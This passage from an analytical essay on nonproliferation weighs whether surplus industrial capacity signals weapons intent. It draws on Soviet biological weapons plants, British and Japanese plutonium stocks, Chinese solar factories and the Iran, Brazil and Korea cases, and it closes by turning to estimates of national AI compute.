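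The best published detail on the buildings comes from Stepnogorsk, which independent Kazakhstan opened to American specialists in the 1990s. Some of what outsiders learned there and at Obolensk, a Biopreparat institute near Moscow, concerned size, but the more incriminating features were matters of design:

| Observation | Size or design | Possible peaceful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At least forty fermenters at Obolensk, each two storeys tall | Size | Vaccines, antibiotics or other microbial products |
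| High-containment areas at both sites | Design | Vaccine work or research on dangerous diseases |
| Steel chamber at Stepnogorsk for testing aerosols and munitions on animals | Design | Testing defences against an attack |
| Bunkers at Stepnogorsk with concrete walls two metres thick | Design | None that suits a drug factory |
| Lines at Stepnogorsk for filling bomblets | Design | None |

Containment is weaker evidence than it appears, because any laboratory that handles dangerous microbes responsibly will have it. Its absence can also mislead, as it did at Al Hakam. The aerosol chamber is more suspicious, but it could have been for defensive work, which the treaty permits. The Russian military gave that explanation for its open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, but defensive work could not explain the bomblet-filling lines.

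The most telling features were the hardest to see from outside. The Stepnogorsk bunkers, for example, looked like small grassy hills. Smithson observes that biological weapons sites generally have few external features visible to satellites, so foreign analysts needed a visit or an informant to learn what was inside.

Another test of the Stepnogorsk plant's purpose is whether it could support itself through its supposed civilian business. After 1993 Kazakhstan tried to turn it into a pharmaceutical company. The buildings cost so much to heat, power and maintain that the company's products were overpriced, and a joint venture with an American firm failed. American specialists who inspected the plant in 1997 found that its buildings did not meet international standards for making medicines. This record is consistent with a plant designed for war, but it is only modest evidence, because many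 ordinary Soviet factories also failed once they had to compete.

### The same suspicion in reverse

Soviet officials wrongly suspected the United States of hiding weapons work inside its own civilian sector. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that security officers had assured them the American programme was continuing. According to the usual theory, the US government had closed its own laboratories and passed the work to universities and companies.

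The United States had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a disinformation campaign which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this a "horrendous mistake". Senior Soviet intelligence officers probably knew that the renunciation was real, but people lower down could not easily have checked. American universities and drug companies had enough laboratories to hide a programme, so measuring the industry would not have shown whether one existed.

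### Where the comparison works

Comparing capacity with need works best on states with small civilian industries. A Soviet purchase of growth medium as large as Iraq's would probably have attracted no attention. Iraq produced so little feed protein that it could not have explained a plant with Stepnogorsk's capacity as civilian.

This makes surplus capacity less useful as a general warning sign, because the states most able to afford a very large weapons programme usually have large industries too. In a country like the Soviet Union, inspectors would do better to check whether particular buildings have features that their stated products don't require, and they would have to go inside to do that.

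## Prestige, industrial policy and bureaucratic momentum as causes of surplus

The Soviet factories at Berdsk and Omutninsk show that a weapons programme can exist without a visible surplus. Surpluses can also arise with no weapons programme behind them, and the argument from surplus to intent works only if this is rare (premise 4). Britain owns more than 100 tonnes of plutonium separated for civilian use, but it has no reactor to burn it in. China has built enough solar factories to make considerably more panels than the world needs. Governments overbuild for several ordinary reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

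| Cause | How the surplus arises | What outsiders should see |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | The government wants the technology as a mark of national standing, whatever the demand for its product | A showpiece plant, a public announcement and often little output |
| Industrial policy | The state subsidises many producers at once | Competing plants, falling prices and rising exports |
| Bureaucratic momentum | An organisation goes on building after the forecast behind the plant has failed | Old published forecasts of high demand, and a stated purpose that keeps changing |
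| Minimum economic size | A small plant would cost too much per unit of output | Plants of similar size in other countries, and a search for outside customers |
| Insurance | The government fears losing its foreign supply | Capacity close to what existing users need, and spending on every step of the supply chain |

Minimum economic size follows from a rule of thumb for chemical plants, in which cost rises with capacity to the power of about 0.6. A plant ten times as large then costs about four times as much, so each unit of capacity is about 60% cheaper. A country that needs a tenth of a standard plant's capacity might reasonably build a larger plant than it needs and try to sell the excess. This is a plausible justification for surplus capacity at a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel behind heavy shielding, but a poor one at a centrifuge plant, because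 the operator installs centrifuges in groups and can stop when there are enough.

Insurance against supply disruptions has become a more common motive since Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia has over 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and a US law will ban imports of its enriched uranium from 2028. As a result, countries are considering their own enrichment plants, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore (2026). A government that only wants insurance should worry about the whole supply chain, but Iran's had gaps at both ends.

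### Britain's civil plutonium

At the end of 2024 Britain held 140.9 tonnes of civil plutonium, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*. Foreign customers, mainly Japanese, owned 24.1 tonnes, and Britain owned the other 116.8. Inspectors usually count 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so the British share could make about 14,600. Britain had no civilian need for it. The government told Parliament in May 2025 that no UK reactor project used plutonium-based fuel, as Parallel Parliament's *Plutonium* (2025) records.

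Weapons intent doesn't explain Britain's civil plutonium stock. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and has a separate military stock of roughly 3 tonnes, whose history the Ministry of Defence published in *Plutonium and Aldermaston*. The civil and military programmes had common origins, since the first civil power stations used a military type of reactor and sent their fuel to the site the military programme used, now called Sellafield. But a government that already had a nuclear arsenal had no obvious military use for a civil stock more than thirty times as large as its military one.

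Some of the surplus was a by-product of reprocessing that the operators considered necessary for safety, because the metal casing on fuel from those first power stations, known as Magnox fuel, corroded in the cooling ponds. They reprocessed nearly 55,000 tonnes of it before the Magnox reprocessing plant closed in 2022. The rest of the surplus came mostly from the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), which had a weaker justification. *Endless Trouble* (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, 2019) covers THORP's history.

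British planners wanted plutonium from the THORP reprocessing plant for fast reactors, which run on plutonium and can produce more of it than they consume. In 1977, when Britain had only a prototype, a public inquiry took seriously a scenario in which the country would have eight fast reactors by 2001 and add two a year after that. The judge in charge reasoned that Britain would need reprocessing "at some time" and should therefore build the plant without delay. In May 1978 the House of Commons voted 224 to 80 against an attempt to stop it.

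The forecast had already proved wrong when construction of THORP began in 1984. Nuclear power had become more expensive, and energy was plentiful. In July 1988 the government announced that it would wind down the fast reactor programme. A week later an MP asked why THORP should still separate plutonium for it (Hansard, 1988). Builders still finished the plant in the early 1990s, at a cost of £2.8 billion in 1989 prices, and it began operating in March 1994.

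Walker, who wrote the political half of *Endless Trouble*, calls this process entrapment. Before construction began, the state-owned operator, British Nuclear Fuels, had signed contracts with foreign utilities, which paid for most of the plant. Governments had exchanged letters of support. British Nuclear Fuels also protected domestic demand for the plant. In 1992 the utility Scottish Nuclear applied to store its spent fuel dry instead of reprocessing it, for an estimated saving of £45 million a year, but dropped the plan under pressure from British Nuclear Fuels and the government. By the mid-1990s utilities had agreed to reprocess most of the fuel from Britain's second-generation reactors without intending to use the plutonium.

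THORP was designed to reprocess 1,200 tonnes of fuel a year but averaged about 400. Even at a third of its capacity, it separated roughly 56 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 7,000 bombs. Low utilisation is therefore poor reassurance when the product lasts for thousands of years and has no buyer. A second plant was supposed to turn the plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel for ordinary reactors, but it made only 13.8 tonnes of fuel between 2002 and 2011, about 1% of its designed output. Investigators put the second plant's lifetime loss at around £2.2 billion.

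Successive governments kept the plutonium as possible fuel. Ministers chose reuse as their preferred policy in 2011, but the companies planning new reactors would not take the fuel. Storage costs taxpayers more than £70 million a year, according to the BBC's *UK to dispose of radioactive plutonium stockpile*. In January 2025 the government decided to immobilise the British-owned stock by locking it into a stable solid, and eventually to bury it. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025), the government cited the security and proliferation risks of indefinite storage and described immobilisation as the quickest and most certain way to put the material "beyond reach".

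Britain has put little of its plutonium stock beyond reach so far. In December 2025 Sellafield processed the first of about 400 cans of plutonium residue, using a cement-based method that doesn't work for the oxide powder that makes up most of the stock. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *UK achieves first plutonium milestone* reports £154 million of funding over five years, part of which will pay for laboratories to test a way of treating the powder. The authority had not chosen a method for the powder when its current strategy took effect in March 2026, though it considers ceramics the most mature option. The government expects major construction to start around the end of the decade. Britain also has no burial site. *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the search has narrowed to west Cumbria and that a repository could open in the 2050s.

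The British case shows that an enormous surplus can have an innocent cause, but not that this happens often in the countries that worry inspectors. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), Britain, France and Russia own about three-quarters of the 379 tonnes of plutonium that governments declare as civilian, and all three already have nuclear weapons. Japan, which owns 44.4 tonnes and has built a large reprocessing plant, is the main exception. Like Japan, Germany had its fuel reprocessed abroad, but it has no separated plutonium left at home, so a surplus was not inevitable.

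### Chinese solar factories

Solar panels have no obvious use as weapons, so they are a good test of how large an innocent surplus can become. At the end of 2024 the world's factories could make roughly 1,100 gigawatts of panels a year, and the world installed about 600 gigawatts that year. More than 80% of the capacity was in China. Chinese factories alone could therefore have supplied almost one and a half times world demand and more than twice China's own demand.

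Industrial policy explains most of this surplus. The central government named solar power a strategic industry, and provinces and cities competed for factories by offering cheap land and credit. Each company had a reason to expand even if the industry already had too much capacity. As predicted, panel prices fell by about half in 2023, exports grew, and several of the largest manufacturers made heavy losses in 2024. In 2025 the government began pressing the industry to cut capacity.

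An analyst who didn't know what solar panels were could have mistaken their surplus for a sign of weapons intent, because the industry was strategic, had state support and could produce far more than the domestic market needed. The comparison doesn't apply directly to nuclear plants, which are few and usually state-owned. It is more relevant to technologies that many subsidised companies build at once, and idle data centres may turn out to be an example.

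### Argentina's enrichment plant

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a plant in Patagonia that it had been building secretly since 1978. The plant was designed to produce 20,000 SWU a year. Argentina's two power reactors ran on natural uranium and needed no enrichment. Its research reactors did need enriched fuel, which the United States had stopped supplying, but the plant's design capacity would have been enough for 24 reactors like the one in Tehran, which needs 830 SWU a year. In principle it was also enough for four bombs a year.

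Prestige explains the announcement well. Argentina's military government made it three weeks before handing power to an elected president, and presented the plant as a national achievement. The plant then ran until 1989 without coming near its design output. But prestige doesn't explain the five years of secrecy before the announcement, because a secret plant can't win public admiration. Argentina may have feared that foreign governments would try to stop the project, and it probably also wanted to keep its options open.

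Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, describes Argentina and Brazil as having started programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have produced weapons. He argues that nuclear officials and the armed forces ran these programmes as private fiefdoms, and that new civilian governments gave them up because the governments' supporters wanted access to world markets. Brazil announced its own enrichment in 1987 and later argued with inspectors about how much of its centrifuges they could see. No evidence has emerged that Argentina decided to build a bomb, so its surplus capacity was probably innocent, or at least built without a decision about weapons.

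### The same motives can produce a bomb

Sagan's work on weapons programmes suggests that prestige and bureaucratic interests can also lead states to seek nuclear weapons, which makes them less reassuring as explanations for surplus capacity. When he wrote, most scholars believed that states build nuclear weapons in response to military threats. Sagan accepted that this explains some cases but proposed two other models. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians promote a weapons programme because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, leaders want nuclear weapons because they think a modern state should have them, just as it should have a national airline.

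India is his best example of domestic politics driving a nuclear weapons programme. China tested a bomb in 1964, but India did not respond with a crash programme. Homi Bhabha, head of its Atomic Energy Commission, campaigned for one and claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and separation plants. Bhabha's successor opposed the idea and stopped the work, but after he died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, who approved the 1974 test. The defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days beforehand and had no say in it. Gandhi's popularity had been at a low point and rose by a third in the month after the explosion.

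South Africa's programme also began among civilians. Its Atomic Energy Board started preliminary work on nuclear explosives in 1971, four years before the arrival of the Cuban troops in Angola that the government later cited as a threat. South African scientists have claimed that they originally wanted explosives for mining and hoped to raise their international standing. The first device was too large for an aircraft to carry, but South Africa went on to build six weapons. An observer in 1974 could have correctly attributed the programme to scientists' ambition and still have badly misjudged where it was heading.

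Sagan admits that the Indian evidence doesn't prove what Gandhi was thinking. A more recent comparison of cases, *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* (2025), argues that security concerns shape domestic politics and norms, so the older security explanation should be kept. Either way, evidence of prestige or bureaucratic ambition can't rule out a weapons programme. If these motives are as common in states with weapons programmes as in states without them, evidence of them has a likelihood ratio of 1.

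### How often states with sensitive plants wanted weapons

The best available count of countries that have been able to make bomb material comes from *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015), which introduced the Nuclear Latency dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. *Almost nuclear* counts 31 such countries, 10 of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. Another 12 had at least one plant with a military purpose but never built an arsenal, and the remaining nine had purely civilian plants.

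So the share of these states with military ambitions was 32% or 71%, depending on whether an analyst counts arsenals or military plants. If a surplus has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, as in the earlier example where half of innocent states overbuild, a state with a surplus would have a 43% chance of having military ambitions when counting arsenals and an 80% chance when counting military plants.

Neither figure is a good base rate for a country under suspicion today. The dataset records whether a state had a plant, not whether the plant exceeded civilian need, so it can't show how many innocent states had a surplus. About 40% of its 241 plants were laboratories, some of which could produce only tiny amounts. The military category includes any plant that the armed forces helped to build or run, but it leaves out states that may only have been hedging. Some secret plants may be missing. The period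 also includes the early Cold War, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, and 31 countries is a small sample.

Fuhrmann and Tkach also found preliminary evidence that other states were less likely to start military disputes with countries that had these plants. If that is right, a government could benefit from an oversized plant without ever deciding to build a bomb. Such a government would not have a weapons programme, but it would be less innocent than British Nuclear Fuels was.

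### Openness, cost and customers

Openness during construction is probably the most useful sign. In the Nuclear Latency dataset, 21 of the 31 countries built at least one plant in secret, and all 21 arguably had weapons programmes, whereas purely civilian plants tended to be public from the start. The pattern may be partly circular, since secrecy makes people suspect a weapons programme. Argentina is one reason not to treat secrecy as proof, and the Fallujah chlorine works in Iraq, where secrecy could also serve to evade sanctions, is another. Openness about a plant's existence is also less reassuring than openness about what happens inside. The Soviet Union's microbiological industry was publicly known, but the weapons work within it was secret. Britain publishes its plutonium holdings every year to the nearest 100 kg, which at least gives outsiders a figure to check.

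Cost overruns are a poor guide to weapons intent, because bureaucratic momentum causes them as readily as a weapons programme does. Who pays and whether anyone is allowed to object are more useful indicators. The Treasury worried about THORP's finances, and in 2000 the plant's customers complained directly to its operator about rising charges and late work. Biopreparat got its money from the Soviet Ministry of Defence. Losses can bankrupt a solar company that overbuilds, but they don't limit a secret weapons plant as long as the government wants it.

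Inspectors can verify a plant's customers more easily than the motives for building it. Foreign utilities accounted for about two-thirds of THORP's first ten years of planned work, and inspectors could have asked any of them whether the contracts were real. The owners of Al Hakam could not show comparable orders. Domestic customers are weaker evidence if the government can pressure them, as Britain's did with Scottish Nuclear. Even real sales don't rule out a second use for the same plant.

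Observers can also watch what a government does once the civilian justification has gone. Britain took more than 36 years after announcing that it would wind down its fast reactors to decide to pay to immobilise the plutonium and make it unusable. In that time, it tried to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel and looked for reactor companies that would accept it. Iran, by contrast, still refuses to give up its uranium enriched to 60%.

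## Why the same nuclear surplus is read differently in allies and adversaries

At the end of 2025, Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for roughly 5,500 bombs at 8 kg each. Its reactors used none of it that year. China treats the stock as a sign that Japan is building a bomb, while the United States has long worried about it but does not read it that way. Both governments rely on the same Japanese figures, so the size of the surplus can't explain their disagreement.

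### Japan's stock and the Rokkasho plant

Most of Japan's plutonium is abroad. According to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), by Japan's Cabinet Office, Britain holds 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8, left over from contracts to reprocess Japanese fuel. The other 9.9 tonnes are in Japan. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025, but the domestic stock grew by 1.3 tonnes that year because mixed-oxide fuel arrived from France for two reactors at Takahama.

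Japan's surplus capacity is in a reprocessing plant that has not yet opened. Japan Nuclear Fuel began building it in 1993 at Rokkasho, a village in northern Japan. The plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would yield 6.6 tonnes of plutonium by the utilities' own figure, cited in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023). The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which advises the cabinet, expects Japanese reactors to use about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in each of the fiscal years 2026 and 2027, and none in 2028. At full capacity, the plant would therefore separate more than nine times as much plutonium a year as the reactors are expected to use in 2026 or 2027.

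The company planned to finish the plant in 1997 but has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The official deadline is the end of March 2027, but Aomori's governor said in May 2026 that the plant would definitely be late again. On 8 June the company finished explaining the design to Japan's nuclear regulator, over half a year behind schedule. The Saitama Shimbun (2026), a regional newspaper, reported that nobody could yet say when the regulator's review would end.

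Japan promised in 1991 not to separate plutonium it could not use, and in July 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stock. *Wagging the Plutonium Dog* (Acton 2015) put the stock at about 47 tonnes, and it has fallen by only about 6% in the decade since. The commission forecasts 43.7 tonnes for March 2027, but up to 45.0 tonnes two years later if the Rokkasho reprocessing plant starts on time. The plant is due to start separating plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027. The factory that will turn the plutonium into fuel is due to start only in fiscal 2030, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026).

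Like Iran, Japan can cite planned reactors as a civilian need. In July 2026 the government set targets of replacing up to five reactors by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). Under the IAEA statute's test of need, these plans would not justify holding any plutonium today.

### Why Japan keeps going

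Acton argues that local politics have trapped Japan. Aomori prefecture had seen a series of government development schemes fail, beginning with a sugar-beet company in 1959, and feared that the reprocessing plant would fail too and leave the prefecture with the country's nuclear waste. In 1995 its governor kept a ship carrying waste from France out of port for a day, until Tokyo promised that Aomori would not become a permanent dump. In 1998 the reprocessing company agreed in writing to take measures such as removing all spent fuel from Rokkasho if reprocessing became extremely difficult.

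When Acton wrote, Rokkasho held about 3,000 tonnes of spent fuel. Officials assumed it would have to go back to the power stations it came from, where cooling ponds were already 69% full on average. Reactors with full ponds would have to shut down. The village also had a financial reason to want the plant, since nuclear subsidies covered about 19% of its spending in 2013.

In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government moved towards closing all of the country's reactors by the 2030s, and its advisers recommended ending reprocessing in that case. The chairman of Rokkasho's village council then threatened to expel the spent fuel and to refuse any more waste from abroad. A week later the government published a draft policy that would close the reactors but continue reprocessing, so Japan would have kept separating plutonium while shutting down the only reactors able to burn it.

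An outside analyst who saw only that policy could easily have mistaken it for a weapons plan. Acton's account is more convincing because the threats and promises are on record and their timing fits his explanation. Many of his interviewees were officials and industry staff, who would prefer an explanation based on village politics to one based on weapons, but the 1998 memorandum is evidence independent of their testimony.

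Domestic politics explains why Japan continues reprocessing, but some Japanese leaders may also value the option of a bomb. Samuels and Schoff describe Japan's policy as "hedged dependence" on American nuclear protection, and argue that analysts can't dismiss the possibility of a nuclear-armed Japan as purely academic. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, national leaders, ministries, companies and prefectural governors can each block a major change in nuclear policy, so such changes are likely to be rare, gradual and openly debated. If that is right, the people who make it hard to stop reprocessing would also make it hard to start a weapons programme, at least an open one.

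### What Washington and Beijing make of it

The United States opposed Japan's pilot reprocessing plant when it began separating plutonium in 1977, but in 1988 gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess American-origin fuel. Acton says Washington usually explains its efforts to reduce such plutonium stocks as a defence against terrorism and, out of courtesy, rarely mentions the risk that the owner might build a bomb. In *Time for a Nuclear Intervention With Japan* (2017), Acton urged the Trump administration to use its leverage over Japan's unused plutonium.

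The United States is calm about Japan's nuclear surplus partly because it has promised to protect Japan. The Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Nuclear Future* names the strength of the US security guarantee as the most prominent factor in Japan's decisions about nuclear weapons. The US government knows more about that guarantee than anyone else does, but it is likely to overestimate how much others trust it.

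China sharpened its criticism after a senior official who advised Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security said in December 2025 that Japan should have nuclear weapons. A Chinese spokesperson responded that Japan had long been stockpiling plutonium far in excess of its civilian needs, according to Prensa Latina (2025). In January, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson discussed a new report on the "nuclear ambitions" of the Japanese right, Xinhua reported. In April, the ministry published its *Working Paper on the Issue of Japan’s Nuclear Armament* (2026) for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. The paper described Japan as "only inches away" from the nuclear threshold and asked the IAEA to inspect Japan more intensively and consider its words as well as its actions.

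The ministry was right about the imbalance between supply and demand, and took its figures from Japan's Cabinet Office. But it wrongly said that Japan had an operational reprocessing plant. Rokkasho has not opened, and Japan is decommissioning the older plant at Tokai. Acton thought the Chinese belief in a military purpose was mistaken. He thought the complaints were partly opportunistic but probably also reflected real concern.

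Kaifu (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, replied that the IAEA had again concluded that all nuclear material in Japan was in peaceful use, and that Rokkasho has the agency's only on-site laboratory in the world. Kaifu added that one nuclear-armed state had stopped reporting its civilian plutonium in 2017. That state is evidently China, because the Cabinet Office's table of national holdings lists China's as "Unreported". China's failure to report doesn't reduce Japan's stock, but it means China is asking for a standard of openness that it doesn't meet.

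China's request to consider words is reasonable. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that Japan could not avoid discussing nuclear weapons, while the government was considering whether to revise its pledge not to make, own or host them (Johnson, 2026, *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). Such remarks are politically risky in Japan, so they are probably better evidence of intent than plutonium that has been there for decades. But they fall well short of a decision, and a revision might only allow Japan to host American weapons. Public opinion is evidence against an intent to build a bomb. In April 75% of respondents to a newspaper poll wanted to keep the pledge. A later poll found 76%, a result that a Chinese spokesperson cited approvingly (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 7, 2026*). Strong public opposition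 makes a Japanese bomb less likely, which weakens the Chinese foreign ministry's own warning.

### Iran before and after 1979

Iran was first an ally of the United States and later an adversary. In 1974 the Shah, then a close American ally, announced a plan to build about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power within some 20 years, although Iran had no power reactor yet. West German and French companies agreed to build the first four, and the United States negotiated to sell eight more. At the rate the Bushehr reactor uses fuel, the whole programme would have needed about 2.3 million SWU a year, roughly 40 times the capacity of Iran's installed centrifuges in early 2025.

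Declassified US documents show that officials were more worried than the planned sales suggest. In a 1974 memorandum, the Pentagon calculated that the reactors would produce enough plutonium for 600 to 700 warheads a year, and warned that an aggressive successor to the Shah might want nuclear weapons. In August that year, US intelligence agencies wrote that they had no doubt Iran would follow other countries in developing such weapons if the Shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and Iran had the necessary industry by then. The Ford and Carter administrations both tried to keep a say over any reprocessing of American fuel. The talks lasted for years, and the revolution ended them before the two governments signed an agreement.

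After 1979 Washington tried to stop other countries from completing even Iran's power reactors at Bushehr. When Russia agreed in 1995 to finish one of them, American officials objected that a country with so much oil and gas did not need nuclear power. The Ford administration, however, had accepted the Shah's argument that nuclear power would free Iranian oil for export.

Some of the new suspicion that Iran had a weapons programme was justified. Revolutionary Iran had lost its American protection and fought an eight-year war in which Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons, so it had stronger reasons to want a bomb. In 1987 it secretly bought centrifuge designs and parts from a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. But none of this affected whether nuclear power made sense for an oil exporter, and American officials seem to have let their view of the government decide their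 estimate of that need.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1970s the United States acted against surplus nuclear capacity in South Korea and Taiwan, although both were its allies. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, and his government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Even a small plant was more than South Korea needed, because it had no working power reactor yet and so had no spent fuel to reprocess. American officials concluded that the plant was for weapons and warned Seoul that it was risking US finance for its next power station, and perhaps the security relationship. South Korea dropped the purchase in January 1976.

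Taiwan ran a Canadian research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion, and was building a small reprocessing laboratory. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing and began dismantling the equipment the next year. The United States kept watching, and made Taiwan shut the reactor permanently in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was a CIA informant left for the United States.

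In both cases American officials saw that an ally had a capability with little civilian use, and they correctly inferred an interest in weapons. But Washington threatened these allies in private and offered them continued protection, whereas it responded to Iran's programme with sanctions and eventually bombs. It has also treated South Korea less generously than Japan. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with South Korea did not grant the long-term consent to reprocess that Japan has had since 1988. South Korea's past partly explains the difference, even though Japan was the ally with the large plutonium surplus.

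### Brazil's covered centrifuges

In 2004, as Brazil prepared to open an enrichment plant at Resende, it put up panels that hid the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, saying it was protecting commercial secrets. The plant was to supply part of the fuel for Brazil's two power reactors, so its declared size was not suspicious. But inspectors who can't see the centrifuges have more difficulty checking that size, even if they can measure the uranium going in and coming out.

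Brazil's armed forces had run a secret nuclear programme until 1990, and Brazil had not joined the Additional Protocol. US secretary of state Colin Powell nonetheless said in October 2004 that Brazil had no intention of building a bomb and did not belong in the same category as Iran or North Korea. By the end of the year, the IAEA had agreed that its inspectors would see the pipes and connections of Brazil's centrifuges but not the whole of each machine.

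Powell had good reasons for optimism. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, Brazil and Argentina had been inspecting each other's plants since the early 1990s, and Brazil had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998. The mutual inspections are especially good evidence because Argentina had a strong interest in catching any cheating. But these reasons don't explain why inspectors needed to see less of a centrifuge in Brazil than elsewhere, since any country with its own design can claim a commercial secret.

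### When unequal reading is justified

The best defence of reading the same surplus differently in allies and adversaries is that a surplus is only one piece of evidence, and the other evidence differs between countries. The conclusion depends on how likely each country was to be seeking weapons before the surplus was considered (the base rate), as well as on how strongly the surplus suggests weapons intent (the likelihood ratio). An analyst who gives two countries' surpluses the same weight can therefore reach opposite conclusions about them without prejudice, provided the base rates are sound.

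| Difference between two states | Does it bear on intent? | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Wide access for inspectors, who find nothing wrong | Yes | It covers what inspectors can reach |
| Past weapons work or breaches of safeguards | Yes | An analyst should count it once |
| Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Somewhat | South Korea and Taiwan had it and doubted it |
| Leaders' talk of wanting a bomb | Somewhat | It should count for the Shah and for Japanese officials too |
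| Friendship with the observer's government | Hardly | It mainly affects how harmful a bomb would be to the observer |

An analyst can easily count a past breach twice. They may start with a high probability of weapons intent because a country has cheated before, and then cite the same cheating as a reason to reject its explanation for a large plant. If the old breach has already raised the starting probability, only new information about the plant should raise it further. The CIA probably made this mistake in its reasoning about Iraqi chlorine.

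Whether a state is an ally matters for policy even when it is weak evidence of intent. The United States doesn't fear British nuclear weapons but would fear Iranian ones, so it can reasonably act against Iran at a probability of weapons intent that it would tolerate in an ally. It should then explain that it fears the consequences more. Officials often say instead that they are more certain of the intent, which requires separate evidence.

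### Selective attention

Yarhi-Milo's work on prior beliefs and vivid impressions gives reason to doubt that officials keep these things separate. *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) describes how two members of the Carter administration interpreted the Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa in 1977 and 1978. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw it as part of a wider pattern of expansion, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as opportunism in a local conflict. They had access to much the same intelligence.

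The book is about how leaders judged great-power rivals and does not cover civilian nuclear plants, but its argument probably applies at least as well to those plants, because estimates of civilian need leave so much room for judgement. An official who trusts Japan will see the 44.4 tonnes as the result of a delayed fuel programme, while one who doesn't will see a reserve of bomb material, and neither has to misstate a number to reach that view.

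Even when it is accurate to read the same surplus differently, the states judged more harshly may stop accepting the rule. Acton notes that Iranians often compared their programme with those of other countries, including Japan, when arguing about whether to accept limits. Brazil has refused to take on the Additional Protocol while the nuclear-armed states keep their arsenals. A government may use such comparisons as an excuse, but they are harder to dismiss when the favoured state has a large surplus.

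### Hiding the country's name

An analyst can check for bias by listing the facts about a state without its name and asking whether the same conclusion follows. The list should include everything that bears on intent, in general terms such as "has a defence treaty with a nuclear-armed state". If restoring the name changes the conclusion, either the list left out a relevant fact or the analyst was responding to the name. In the first case, the analyst should add the fact and apply the same criterion to every other state.

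Japan has enough plutonium at home for about 1,200 bombs, a large reprocessing plant it can't yet use and a minister who wants to debate nuclear weapons. It also publishes its stocks, gives inspectors unusually good access and has a well-documented domestic reason for its surplus. If analysts saw these facts without the country's name, most would probably conclude that it could build a bomb but had not decided to. China's assertion that Japan has a "strong intention" of seeking nuclear weapons goes beyond the facts. Americans tend to make too little of them by discussing the plutonium mainly as a target for terrorists, when the same facts would lead a careful reader to ask what Japan might do if the United States left the alliance.

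In 2025 Iran had uranium enriched to 60%, no civilian use for it and a record of undeclared nuclear work, a combination that would worry inspectors in any state, including an American ally such as Belgium. The American objection to the Bushehr reactor in 1995 was weaker, at least as an argument about need, because Washington had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts about oil and electricity 20 years earlier.

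The test is imperfect because anyone who works on the subject will recognise Japan from a single line, and a biased analyst can choose which facts go on the list. It helps to decide what the list covers before looking at any country and to have someone else fill it in. For Resende in 2004, the list would have included hidden centrifuges, and Powell would have had to explain why they mattered less in Brazil.

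## Whether a country's civilian need for AI compute can be estimated

An analyst who drew up such a list for AI could roughly estimate a country's capacity but would have little idea what to enter for its need. Outside estimates of the compute inside China are fairly close to the Chinese government's own figure. But estimates of what a population needs can differ several hundredfold, even when they all rest on defensible assumptions.

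### How much compute countries have

AI chips vary so much in speed that analysts count them in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates the world's total AI compute from chip sales, using earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press (*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). By January 2026 the total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Stanford HAI (2026) gives 17.1 million, and another Epoch AI figure is 20 million. Much of the difference is probably due to the date of each count, since the compute sold each quarter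 has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

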